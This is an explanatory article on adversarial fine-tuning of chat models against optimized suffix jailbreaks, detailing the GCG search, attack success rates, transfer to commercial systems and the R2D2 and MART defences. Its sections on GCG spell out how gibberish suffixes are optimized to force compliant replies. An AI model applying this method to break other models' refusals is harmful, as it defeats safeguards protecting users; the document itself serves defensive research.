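# Adversarial training of language models against optimized suffix attacks

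## Suffix attacks and the idea of training against them

Adversarial training against suffix attacks fine-tunes a chat model to keep refusing harmful requests when an attacker appends an adversarial suffix to them. The suffix is a string that mostly reads as gibberish. A search program builds it from tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), keeping whatever makes the model more likely to comply. The defence runs the same search during fine-tuning, against the model's current weights, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. The best-known version is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues introduced in *HarmBench* (2024) along with a benchmark for attacks and defences.

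### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model on a very large amount of internet text, much of it objectionable, and then fine-tune it into a chat assistant. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning shifts the chat model toward answers the reward model scores highly. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline unsafe requests.

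What a model learns from refusal training can be rather shallow. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the internal signal behind refusals in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, to what the model had learned in training about the first token of a refusal. When refusals in the training data repeatedly opened with the same words, the learning was concentrated in a few directions of the model's activations, and refusals were easier to remove by editing those activations. This is a case study of one small model, and editing activations is a different attack from adding a suffix. However, suffix attacks also target the opening words of the reply.

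A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a refusal-trained model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. Until 2023 people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand, inventing scenarios that misled the model. Each one took manual effort, and researchers who tried to automate the process reported that their search methods could not produce reliable attacks.

### The suffix as an optimization problem

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published a search that did work, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG. The attacker leaves the harmful request *x* as it is and adds a suffix *s* of *m* tokens. The attacker also picks a target string *t*, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search then looks for the suffix that makes this opening as likely as possible:

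$$\min_{s \in \{1,\dots,V\}^m} \; -\log p_\theta(t \mid x + s), \qquad \log p_\theta(t \mid x+s) = \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid x + s,\, t_{<i})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and *x + s* is the request and suffix inside the usual chat formatting. The attacker controls only the user's part of the chat. The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin its response with the target string, and about 2.3 when it has a one in ten chance of doing so.

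The choice of target is based on the observation, from manual jailbreaking, that a model tends to keep complying once it has begun. Zou and colleagues decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because a request has many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would work only for that request. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too general, since a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. The target string therefore restates the request, which ties the compliance to the harmful content.

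### One step of GCG

GCG uses the gradient as a rough guide to which token swaps are worth trying, then tries some of them. Gradient descent cannot adjust a suffix in small steps because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Trying every suffix is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens would give 10⁸⁰ suffixes of length 20.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This yields one number per vocabulary token per position, a linear estimate of what would happen to the loss if that token stood there.
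2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw a batch of candidate suffixes at random from the shortlists, each differing from the current suffix in one token.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its actual loss. The linear estimate is unreliable for a jump from one token to a quite different one, so this check is needed.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and begin again.

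Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 20-token suffixes, shortlists of 256 and batches of 512 candidates, which comes to 256,000 candidate evaluations per suffix. An older method, AutoPrompt, differs mainly in fixing one position in advance at each step, whereas GCG draws candidates from all positions. This made a large difference on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model, where GCG forced the exact harmful string in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%.

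All those evaluations make GCG slow. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes for a single test case (one request with its suffix) on a 7-billion-parameter model, running on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is close to too slow for a defender to use in training. A fine-tuning run that attacked 1,000 requests from scratch would need about 333 GPU-hours for the attacks alone. The weights would also change with each update, so suffixes from early in the run would no longer be optimized against the current model.

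### Attack success rate and judges

A low loss means only that the model is likely to start its reply in the right way. Whether the reply is in fact harmful compliance is a separate matter, which researchers settle with a judge, usually a classifier or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that the judge marks as successes. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for *N* test cases aimed at a behaviour *y*,

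$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where *x*ᵢ is now the whole test case, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply and *c* is the judge, returning 1 or 0. They have the model always emit its most likely next token, so that a given prompt always produces the same reply.

The measured attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how replies are judged. Early work often searched the reply for stock refusal phrases and counted a success when it found none, so evasive, off-topic or nonsensical replies without those phrases also counted. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, using AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues compiled. The ASR was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge.

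Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as their judge. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for AdvBench's phrase matching. They count a clear attempt at the harmful task as a successful attack even if the result is wrong, such as buggy code, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe. StrongREJECT, which Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) used as a second measure in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, is stricter and requires the reply to contain useful forbidden information. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the number of tokens generated could shift a phrase-matching ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed the number at 512.

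Comparing ASRs from different papers is therefore risky. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG results for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench that range from 23.7% to 88%, and attributes much of the spread to the randomness of the search. Some of the spread comes from differences in setup. Zou and colleagues got the 88% with one shared suffix, on the 25 requests they had optimized it for, but got 56% when they optimized a separate suffix for each request. A comparison between two models is most meaningful when one team tested both with the same judge and attack setup.

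### Access to the model, and when the attacker runs the search

GCG is a white-box attack because it needs gradients, which the attacker can compute only with the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimizes a suffix on a different model and then tries it unchanged on the target.

Suffixes transferred between models surprisingly well, given that they were optimized for particular weights. Zou and colleagues optimized a few suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them with 388 harmful requests on commercial systems. They counted a request as successful if any of the suffixes worked. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 (1.8% without a suffix), 46.9% on GPT-4 (8.0% without) and 2.1% on Claude 2 (0% without). The GPT-3.5 result may overstate how well the method transfers,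 since Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this resemblance helped. They also found that transfer got worse late in the search, when the suffixes had begun to overfit the models they were optimized on.

The same issue comes up when someone tests a defence. The tester can run attack prompts made earlier on another model (replayed attacks) or search for new ones on the defended model itself (regenerated attacks). Lan and colleagues relied mainly on replay, which they call "fixed-source" evaluation, because it holds the attack constant across training checkpoints. They warn against reading the result as worst-case robustness. Fine-tuning of almost any kind shifts the weights, so a suffix tuned to the old weights may stop working just because of the mismatch, while some other suffix would work as well as ever.

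Regenerating suffixes on the target model is a harder test than replaying existing ones, although it still measures only what one search finds within one budget. *AnchorRep* (2026) uses both tests, replaying suffixes made on 20 source models against other models and running GCG directly on the target for 500 steps. Before any defence was added, direct GCG succeeded on 5% of requests against Llama-3-8B and 77% against Mistral. The paper plausibly attributes the gap to Meta's safety training, but the 5% is a lower bound on Llama-3's vulnerability, because a longer or better search could succeed on more requests.

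### Training as a min-max problem

The idea of training on attacks comes from image classification. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described adversarial images, which networks misclassify although a person cannot tell them from ordinary ones. It suggested that these images may be so rare that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet lie close to nearly every image in it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), generating adversarial images with a fast one-step attack and training on them cut a network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

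Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the procedure its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For each image *x* with label *y*, the inner maximization searches for the change δ that most increases the classifier's loss, within a set *S* of permitted changes (in their experiments, each pixel's value could change only by a small amount). The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these worst-case images. In practice, training alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the resulting images. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

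If the inner problem is truly solved and the loss is still small, no permitted change can fool the model. An attack that misses the worst permitted change gives no such guarantee. Mądry and colleagues restarted their gradient attack from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not do much better. The attack also took little enough computation to repeat at every training step, and later work reduced the computation further. Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR10 classifier to 45% accuracy under attack in 6 minutes, less than a third of the time GCG takes to produce one suffix.

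Carried over to suffixes, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{s}\, \log p_\theta(t \mid x + s)\Big]$$

The inner part is the GCG objective with its sign flipped, and the outer part makes the compliant opening unlikely even under the best suffix. GCG does not reliably reach the inner maximum, so the defender trains against an underestimate of the worst case. According to *Claudini* (2026), GCG has more than 30 descendants, and search algorithms written by AI agents now outperform them. The formula also does not cover harmless requests. A model that answered everything with a refusal or noise would satisfy it perfectly, so any usable version must also reward ordinary helpfulness.

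### Small perturbations and forbidden outputs

Mazeika and colleagues argue that the analogy with image classifiers is limited. An attack on an image classifier makes a small, bounded change that preserves the meaning of the input, and the defender wants the answer to stay the same. Here adversarial training makes the model smoother, meaning that nearby inputs give nearby outputs. In red teaming a language model, which means attacking it to find its failures, the attacker may write anything, at any length. The defender wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the input. The researchers describe adversarial training in this setting as restricting what the model can output.

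Valid attacks are easier to define for jailbreaks than for text classifiers. Changing enough words in a film review can change its true sentiment from positive to negative, so an attack on a classifier needs rules about which changes are fair. Zou and colleagues point out that no rewording of a prompt should unlock harmful content, so jailbreaks need no such rules. But training becomes far more demanding, because the inner maximization should now range over every possible prompt. GCG covers only a small part of that space, since it leaves the request intact and adds about 20 tokens after it. Even a perfect solution to the suffix problem would guarantee nothing about a persuasive paragraph or a role-play scenario. Whether training against suffixes teaches the model something more general is an empirical question.

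At the end of the GCG paper, Zou and colleagues suggested attacking a model during fine-tuning and repeatedly training it on the correct response, with harmless queries mixed in. They asked whether the defended model would withstand an attacker who ran more search steps, and whether it would keep its abilities. They had little reason for confidence from computer vision, where practitioners almost never used the best defences. Those defences took a lot of computation to train, lowered accuracy on ordinary images and usually protected only against a narrowly defined kind of attack.

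## Training on stored harmful prompts in 2023

In the months after GCG appeared, two groups tried adversarial fine-tuning with attacks that took much less compute to produce than GCG's. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, mixed a stored set of harmful prompts into ordinary training data. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, had a second language model write new attack prompts between rounds of fine-tuning. Neither method ran a token search against the model at every training step.

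### Earlier searches on text classifiers

Both the search and training against it predate chat models. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news articles by topic. It used one forward and one backward pass through the classifier to estimate how much each possible character swap would raise the loss. GCG makes the same kind of estimate for token swaps.

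Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained the classifier on articles altered in this way, which lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. To save time, the training attack made all its swaps at once after a single backward pass, while the test attack searched step by step. They attributed the remaining 69% success rate mainly to this difference. They noted that computer vision had the same problem, where the strongest attacks were too slow to train on but succeeded against models trained on weaker ones.

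*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used white-box access to find short token sequences that work on any input they are attached to. These triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on examples where it should recognize that one sentence follows from another. They also transferred to other models, as GCG suffixes later did.

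Aligned chat models were harder to attack. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported tests in which a successful attack input was guaranteed to exist, but the best text attacks failed to find it. With attacks this weak, nobody could tell a robust model from a fragile one. Zou and colleagues observed that developers had mostly aimed alignment training at "natural" attacks, which people write by hand. Among other questions, they left open whether more of this training would by itself give some protection against optimized suffixes.

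### Human-written prompts as a substitute for GCG

Jain and colleagues came close to testing that in September 2023. They had set out to do adversarial training in the usual sense, with new attacks in every batch, but GCG was too slow. They estimated that it required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision. Instead of optimized attacks, they used prompts from a large dataset that Anthropic had collected from human red-teamers, who were trying to provoke a chat model into harmful replies.

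The model was LLaMA-1-7B, a base model from Meta with no chat training, and the ordinary data was Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions with answers. Training on harmful prompts alone soon produced a model that refused everything, so each training example was a harmful prompt with probability 0.2 (the mixing rate) and an Alpaca instruction otherwise. Both the base model and a version already fine-tuned on Alpaca were trained this way.

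They compared two training signals for the harmful prompts. One was ordinary gradient descent on a stock refusal *r*, beginning "I am sorry, as an AI model". The other added gradient ascent on *h*, the inappropriate reply stored with the prompt in the dataset. In effect, the two versions minimize

$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \log p_\theta(h \mid x)$$

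Jain and colleagues considered the model unusable after adding the ascent and reported no ASR for it. At a mixing rate of 0.2, it answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". At 0.1 and 0.05, it still repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt. A likely cause is that the added term has no lower limit. It keeps falling as the probability of *h* approaches zero, so training can keep lowering the loss long after the harmful reply has become improbable, at the expense of the model's other replies.

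Descent on the refusal alone left a working model, with these results:

| Starting model | Harmful prompts mixed in | AlpacaEval win rate | ASR without suffix | ASR with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 48.51% | 95% | 96% |
| LLaMA | rate 0.2, 3 epochs | 44.97% | 94% | 96% |
| Alpaca | rate 0.2, 500 steps | 47.39% | 89% | 95% |

AlpacaEval measures general quality by having a judge model compare each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is how often the judge picks the new answer. Mixing in harmful prompts gave essentially no protection against the suffix, and it lowered the win rate by 3.5 points when training started from LLaMA and by 1.1 points when it started from Alpaca.

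This negative result is a weak test of adversarial training. The undefended model complied with 95% of harmful requests without any suffix, so there was hardly any refusal behaviour for a suffix to break. The Alpaca row is the most informative because the extra training lowered the ASR on plain requests by six points, and adding the suffix raised it by the same six points.

Jain and colleagues also reused a 20-token suffix that they had optimized for 500 steps on Vicuna and Guanaco, not on the models they trained. A suffix regenerated on the trained models would probably have worked at least as well. They scored replies by searching for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate compliance. The defence still failed, but the experiment provides limited evidence about training on optimized attacks, which it did not try. Jain and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and were not surprised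 by the result.

Other defences in the same paper did much better. A filter that rejects prompts to which a language model assigns very low probability caught nearly every GCG suffix, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached Vicuna cut the ASR from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix, and lowered AlpacaEval performance by about 10%. When Jain and colleagues changed GCG's objective to also favour fluent suffixes, the search could not achieve both goals and its success rate dropped.

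The difficulty of searching over text made prompt filters harder to evade, but it also made attacks harder to generate for training. Jain and colleagues concluded that large-scale adversarial training was unappealing for language models.

### Why a stored set leaves the search free

Training on a stored set *D* solves only the outer half of the min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

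Training on the stored prompts *D* does not include an inner search for the worst suffix. Even if the model learns to refuse every prompt in *D* with near certainty, an attacker can then run GCG on the finished weights. The training loss did not penalize the suffix that this search finds, because the suffix was never in *D*. The model will resist it only if what it learned from the stored prompts generalizes to it. Human red-team prompts are readable sentences, so the model would have to generalize from ordinary language to strings of gibberish.

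Storing GCG suffixes instead of human prompts would remove that mismatch, but the model could still lower its loss by learning to refuse only those strings and similar ones. There are far too many possible 20-token suffixes for any stored set to cover. The model also learns little from stored suffixes once its updated weights resist them, so the defender would need to keep finding new ones that work.

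### MART's four rounds

Ge and colleagues did update their attacks, though only a few times. They began with about 2,400 harmful prompts written by people, using some 1,700 for training and the rest for testing. The attacker and the target both started as copies of one LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions. They first trained the attacker to read one harmful prompt and write another of the same category and style. Each round then went as follows:

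1. The attacker reads prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers the new prompts.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker, each paired with the earlier prompt that it imitated.
5. Answers that score well on both measures become training examples for the target.

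Unlike training on one stock refusal, using a helpfulness score keeps the target from learning to refuse curtly. In one example, a flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so Ge and colleagues left it out. For a question about dodging taxes, they kept an answer that explained the law and then listed legal ways to pay less.

Because the target learns from its own good answers, a prompt that breaks it usually gives it nothing to learn from in that round. Successful attacks therefore train the attacker, while the target trains mostly on attacks it has already withstood. Ge and colleagues got more good answers in the first round by adding a safety instruction to the prompts, and in the last round by sampling several answers to each prompt.

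They measured a violation rate, the share of answers that the safety reward model scored below 0.5:

| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval (held-out prompts from their own set) | 31.38% | 15.43% | 10.11% | 5.85% | 4.79% |
| Anthropic Harmless (an outside set) | 26.73% | 15.05% | 9.99% | 7.31% | 6.92% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.74% | 31.89% | 20.33% | 10.21% |

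In the second round, the target looked about a third safer on both fixed test sets than it had in the first, but the attacker's new prompts succeeded slightly more often than before. Updating the attack matters because the fixed sets alone would not have shown this increase.

The drop on SafeEval was 84.7%, but the reward model that scored the answers had also selected the training data, so the trained model may have overfit to its scores. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The same raters put Llama-2-70B-Chat, which Meta had trained with extensive manual red-teaming, at 4.2%. Between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3–4% on the team's own test questions and barely changed on AlpacaEval.

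Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still succeeded, too few to provide training data for another round. They suggested adding other sources of attacks, such as GCG or human red-teamers, and extending the method to longer conversations. *MTSA* (2025), which studied multi-turn dialogue, used MART as a baseline.

### An attacker model compared with token search

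MART's attacker model does not use the target's gradients. It generates prompts similar to those that worked on an earlier version of the target, and these may not work on the current one. GCG, by contrast, tests every token swap against the current model. MART's attacker therefore approximates the inner maximization much more loosely than GCG does, and MART rarely updates it. Within each round, the target trains on a fixed batch of prompts while its weights change. But MART's prompts are readable and varied, which suits a defence against people who write their own jailbreaks.

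Ge and colleagues also tried GCG suffixes in place of the attacker's prompts. In one version they optimized a shared suffix against a specific model, and in another they transferred a suffix optimized on four smaller LLaMA and Guanaco models. The suffixes drew more harmful answers in the first round than any other attack in the comparison, but became less effective after the target's first safety fine-tuning. Training on them also produced only mediocre gains on SafeEval, whose prompts contain no suffixes.

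Ge and colleagues suggested that the attack became less effective because a model can easily learn to spot an ungrammatical string that always sits at the end of the request. That is plausible, but the transferred suffixes may also have become less effective simply because fine-tuning had changed the model's weights. The weak gains on SafeEval are harder to dismiss, and are an early sign that training against suffixes may do little to stop attacks written in ordinary language.

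### Too weak or too slow

By the end of 2023, a defender could choose between attacks that needed little compute but did not find the worst inputs and a strong attack that took too long. PEZ, a more efficient gradient-based text optimizer, failed to force a single exact target string when Zou and colleagues tested it against an aligned model. GCG worked, but it was slow compared with training. Jain and colleagues' whole Alpaca fine-tuning run took about half a day on four graphics cards, which could have produced only about 144 GCG suffixes in that time, even at the speed that Mazeika and colleagues measured on a faster card.

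If GCG is weakened until it fits into training, the model may remain vulnerable to stronger attacks, as the classifier trained on HotFlip's quick attack was to the slower one. Jain and colleagues listed finding a good approximation to the min-max objective among the field's open problems. A few months later, Mazeika and colleagues proposed one in which the search continues from partly optimized test cases instead of starting from scratch.

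## How R2D2 runs the attack during training

R2D2 fits GCG into fine-tuning by spreading each search over many weight updates. It keeps a pool of test cases, each with its own target string. Before every update, it draws a few test cases, runs a few GCG steps on each against the current model, and trains on the results. It returns the improved suffixes to the pool, so the next time it draws the same test case, the search resumes where it stopped. Mazeika and colleagues used GCG as the training attack because they found it the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2.

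### Reusing old attacks

The idea of keeping old attacks comes from image classification. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained robust classifiers in about the time ordinary training takes. Adversarial training is usually slow because each step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With a seven-step attack, it takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

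The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues uses each backward pass to make both a weight update and an attack step. The pass that computes how to change the weights can also compute how to change the image, with almost no extra computation. The method repeats this several times on the same batch of images so that the attack can build up, and goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch.

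On CIFAR10, training took 785 minutes with the free method at eight repeats per batch, 5,418 minutes with the seven-step method, and 780 minutes with no attack. Under a 20-step attack, the free method's classifier got 46.8% of images right, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step method's. The free method's classifier was slightly less accurate on ordinary images, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%.

The leftover perturbation helps even though the new batch contains different images. *SORA* (2026) links this to universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. R2D2 needs a weaker assumption because each suffix stays with its own request and target string, and only the model has changed since the last search. If the weights have changed little, most of the suffix should still work, and a few token swaps may be enough to repair it.

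However, each update trains the model to resist the suffixes that R2D2 has just improved, so even a small change in the weights could make a suffix much less effective.

R2D2 does not adopt the shared backward pass. Sharing it would save very little time, since GCG needs only one backward pass per step and spends nearly all its time running the model on candidate token swaps.

### The training loop

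The algorithm has six settings, written here with the letters that Mazeika and colleagues use.

1. Fill the pool with *N* test cases *x*ᵢ, each paired with a target string *t*ᵢ.
2. Draw *n* test cases from the pool at random.
3. Run *m* GCG steps on each of them, using the model's current weights, and store the new versions in the pool.
4. Compute the losses. An away loss and a toward loss apply to the updated test cases, and an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations preserves the model's usefulness.
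5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of these losses.
6. After every *L* updates, pick *K* percent of the pool at random and reset those test cases.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the model has had *M* updates. Leaving out the resets, and writing the weight update as plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one pass through the loop is

$$x_i \leftarrow \mathrm{GCG}_m(x_i, t_i;\, \theta) \ \text{ for the } n \text{ drawn cases}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}\big)$$

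The left half roughly approximates the inner maximization in the min-max problem, and the right half is the outer minimization. The weights stay fixed during the search, and the suffixes stay fixed during the weight update. Unlike in MART, every harmful prompt the model trains on has just been optimized for a few search steps against the current weights.

### The published run

Mazeika and colleagues trained one model with these settings:

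| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *M* | Weight updates | 500 |
| *N* | Test cases in the pool | 180 |
| *n* | Test cases drawn per update | 8 |
| *m* | GCG steps on each drawn test case | 5 |
| *K* | Share of the pool reset each time | 20% |
| *L* | Weight updates between resets | 50 |

R2D2 training started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no chat training, so the model had to learn to hold a conversation, to refuse, and to keep refusing under attack in the same run. The harmless conversations came from UltraChat, a large set of instructional dialogues, and the training code built on the code for Zephyr 7B.

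Zephyr 7B is a chat model that other developers built from the same Mistral base. They trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful outputs, which makes it a natural baseline. The name "Zephyr 7B + R2D2" is a little misleading because the R2D2 run did not start from Zephyr's weights.

The trained model is available for download as Center for AI Safety's *zephyr_7b_r2d2* (2024), with weights dating from 26 February 2024. The download lists 7.24 billion parameters, so it is a complete model rather than a small add-on to Mistral. Full fine-tuning would produce such a file, but so would training a small set of extra weights and merging them into the model before release, so the number of weights R2D2 trained cannot be determined from the file alone.

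None of the six settings fixes the suffix length, and the loop works the same way for any length. GCG suffixes are usually 20 tokens long.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) used R2D2 as a baseline for its own defence, running the official code with the default settings, which it described as "highly optimized". Someone who applies R2D2 to a different model or dataset probably cannot count on those settings working as well.

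### How much search each test case gets

R2D2 draws 500 × 8 = 4,000 test cases over the run, or about 22 draws for each of the 180 places in the pool. Each draw gets five GCG steps, for a total of 20,000. At the usual 500 steps per suffix, an attacker could optimize only 40 suffixes in that many steps.

Each test case is drawn about once every 22 updates on average and then gets five attack steps. Between resets, the average place in the pool is drawn 2.2 times and gets about 11 steps. Because the draws are random, about one place in ten is never drawn in that period. The assumption that the weights have moved little therefore has to hold over about 22 updates on average, whereas in free adversarial training the attack takes a step at every update.

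Each reset hits a fifth of the pool, so a test case lasts five reset periods on average, or 250 updates. If training went on indefinitely, the average test case would receive

$$\frac{n\,m}{N} \times \frac{L}{K/100} = \frac{8 \times 5}{180} \times \frac{50}{0.2} \approx 56 \text{ GCG steps}$$

before R2D2 discarded it. The actual run ends after 500 updates, which cuts many test cases short. R2D2 starts 180 test cases at the beginning and restarts 36 at each reset. The tenth reset comes after the last update and has no effect, so there are 180 + 9 × 36 = 504 starts, and the 20,000 steps come to about 40 for each. Around 24 test cases should escape every reset. Even these get only about 111 steps on average, less than a quarter of what an ordinary GCG attack uses.

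The same number of steps also improves a suffix less than it would in an ordinary attack. GCG normally makes all its swaps against one fixed model. In R2D2, the early swaps were chosen against an earlier version of the model, which has since learned to resist them, so some later steps only restore effectiveness the suffix had lost.

### What the shortcut saves

Generating a new GCG attack for each of the 4,000 draws would take about 1,330 GPU-hours, at 20 minutes per test case. The whole published run, including fine-tuning, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

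The saving on the search alone should be larger than in this comparison. If the 20 minutes are for a 500-step attack, five steps take 12 seconds, and all the search in the run would take about 13 GPU-hours at that speed. The remaining time presumably went into training on UltraChat and the overhead of running a search inside a multi-GPU training job.

The search still took a lot of computation by the standards of fine-tuning. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, counted 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for each test case that R2D2 updates. That is 513 forward passes per GCG step, which fits the usual batch of 512 candidates plus one pass for the gradient. Training on the finished test case takes only a few passes.

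Their figure for the whole run, 165.6 million passes, is harder to accept. They pair it with 2,000 iterations and a batch size of 256, but Mazeika and colleagues give 500 updates and 8 test cases. With the published settings, the search would need about 10.3 million passes, a sixteenth as many.

Xhonneux and colleagues also timed one R2D2 weight update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100. At that speed, 500 updates would take 218 GPU-hours and 2,000 would take 871. The first total is much closer to the 128 GPU-hours that Mazeika and colleagues reported, so their count of 500 updates seems more accurate.

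### Why R2D2 resets part of the pool

Mazeika and colleagues added the resets to make the suffixes more diverse. Because GCG changes only one token at a time, a suffix tends to stay close to its earlier versions. Without resets, the model would train on the same 180 slowly changing strings for the whole run and could overfit to them, much as it would to a stored set.

A reset discards the optimized suffix and restarts GCG on the same request. The new search usually produces a different suffix, because GCG draws its candidates at random and the model has changed since the previous start. The published run had 504 starts, so the model trained against nearly three times as many separate searches as the 180 it would have had without resets. Resets also bring early-stage suffixes back into training, which may help keep the model from specializing in resisting heavily optimized ones.

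Resetting the pool more often makes the search shallower. Doubling the reset rate would halve the number of steps that an average test case receives before it is replaced. The defender could compensate with a smaller pool, which would cover fewer requests, or with more GCG steps per draw, which would take more computation. R2D2's 20,000 steps are too few for both a wide variety of suffixes and a thorough search for each.

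### What the pool may miss

A pool of 180 test cases contains at most 180 different harmful requests. HarmBench forbids defenders from tuning on its test behaviours or close equivalents, so a model can do well on the benchmark only if its refusals generalize to new requests. The wording of the training requests may be a bigger limitation than their number. Xhonneux and colleagues, who reused HarmBench's adversarial training data, noticed that most requests are commands like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model could learn to associate refusal with this style as well as with the harmful content.

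Every attack in the pool also has the same layout, a request followed by a suffix, even after resets. For each request, R2D2 searches for suffixes that make the model begin its response with a fixed target string, but an attacker can choose a different target.

The shallow search is a problem even for attacks in exactly this format, as it was for the classifier trained on HotFlip's quick attack. It is less of a problem for R2D2, because its suffixes accumulate dozens of steps over several draws. But each draw adds only five steps throughout the run, even as the model becomes harder to attack.

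*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) illustrates how much more search a hardened model can require. It tests a deliberately simple defence in which the model must never write the word "purple". GCG broke an undefended instruction-tuned Llama model with a 20-token suffix after 100 steps. After adversarial training, the attack needed a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps. For Llama-2-Chat with adversarial training, it needed a 200-token suffix, 3,000 steps and a handwritten starting text.

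These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from a different task and describe the single best suffix for each model. The pattern is also not uniform, since GCG needed fewer steps against an adversarially trained Vicuna than against one with ordinary preference training. Still, an average R2D2 test case receives 40 to 56 steps, which is close to what GCG needed on that task against undefended models and far below what it needed against most of the defended ones.

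A low loss on the pool becomes harder to interpret as training goes on. The model may have become robust, or five GCG steps at a time may no longer be enough to find the suffixes that still work. An attacker with the finished weights can search against a fixed model, using longer suffixes and as many steps as their hardware allows.

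## Pushing away from harm and pulling toward refusal

R2D2 trains a model on prompts generated by GCG. Of the three training losses, the away loss lowers the probability of the harmful target string, and the toward loss raises the probability of a refusal.

### The three losses

For a test case *x* with target string *t*, Mazeika and colleagues define the away and toward losses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

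Here *r* is a refusal string, the same for every test case. The away loss is close to zero when the target string is very unlikely and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The third loss is the usual instruction-tuning loss, −log *p*(*y* | *u*), where *u* is a harmless conversation and *y* is the dataset's reply to it.

R2D2's published algorithm adds the three losses without weights and specifies no cut-offs, the values below which a loss stops counting. Weights and cut-offs can affect the result, so anyone reproducing R2D2 needs to check the released training code for them. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) removed the cut-offs from a related method that attacks embeddings instead of tokens, and reported that this made their models more robust.

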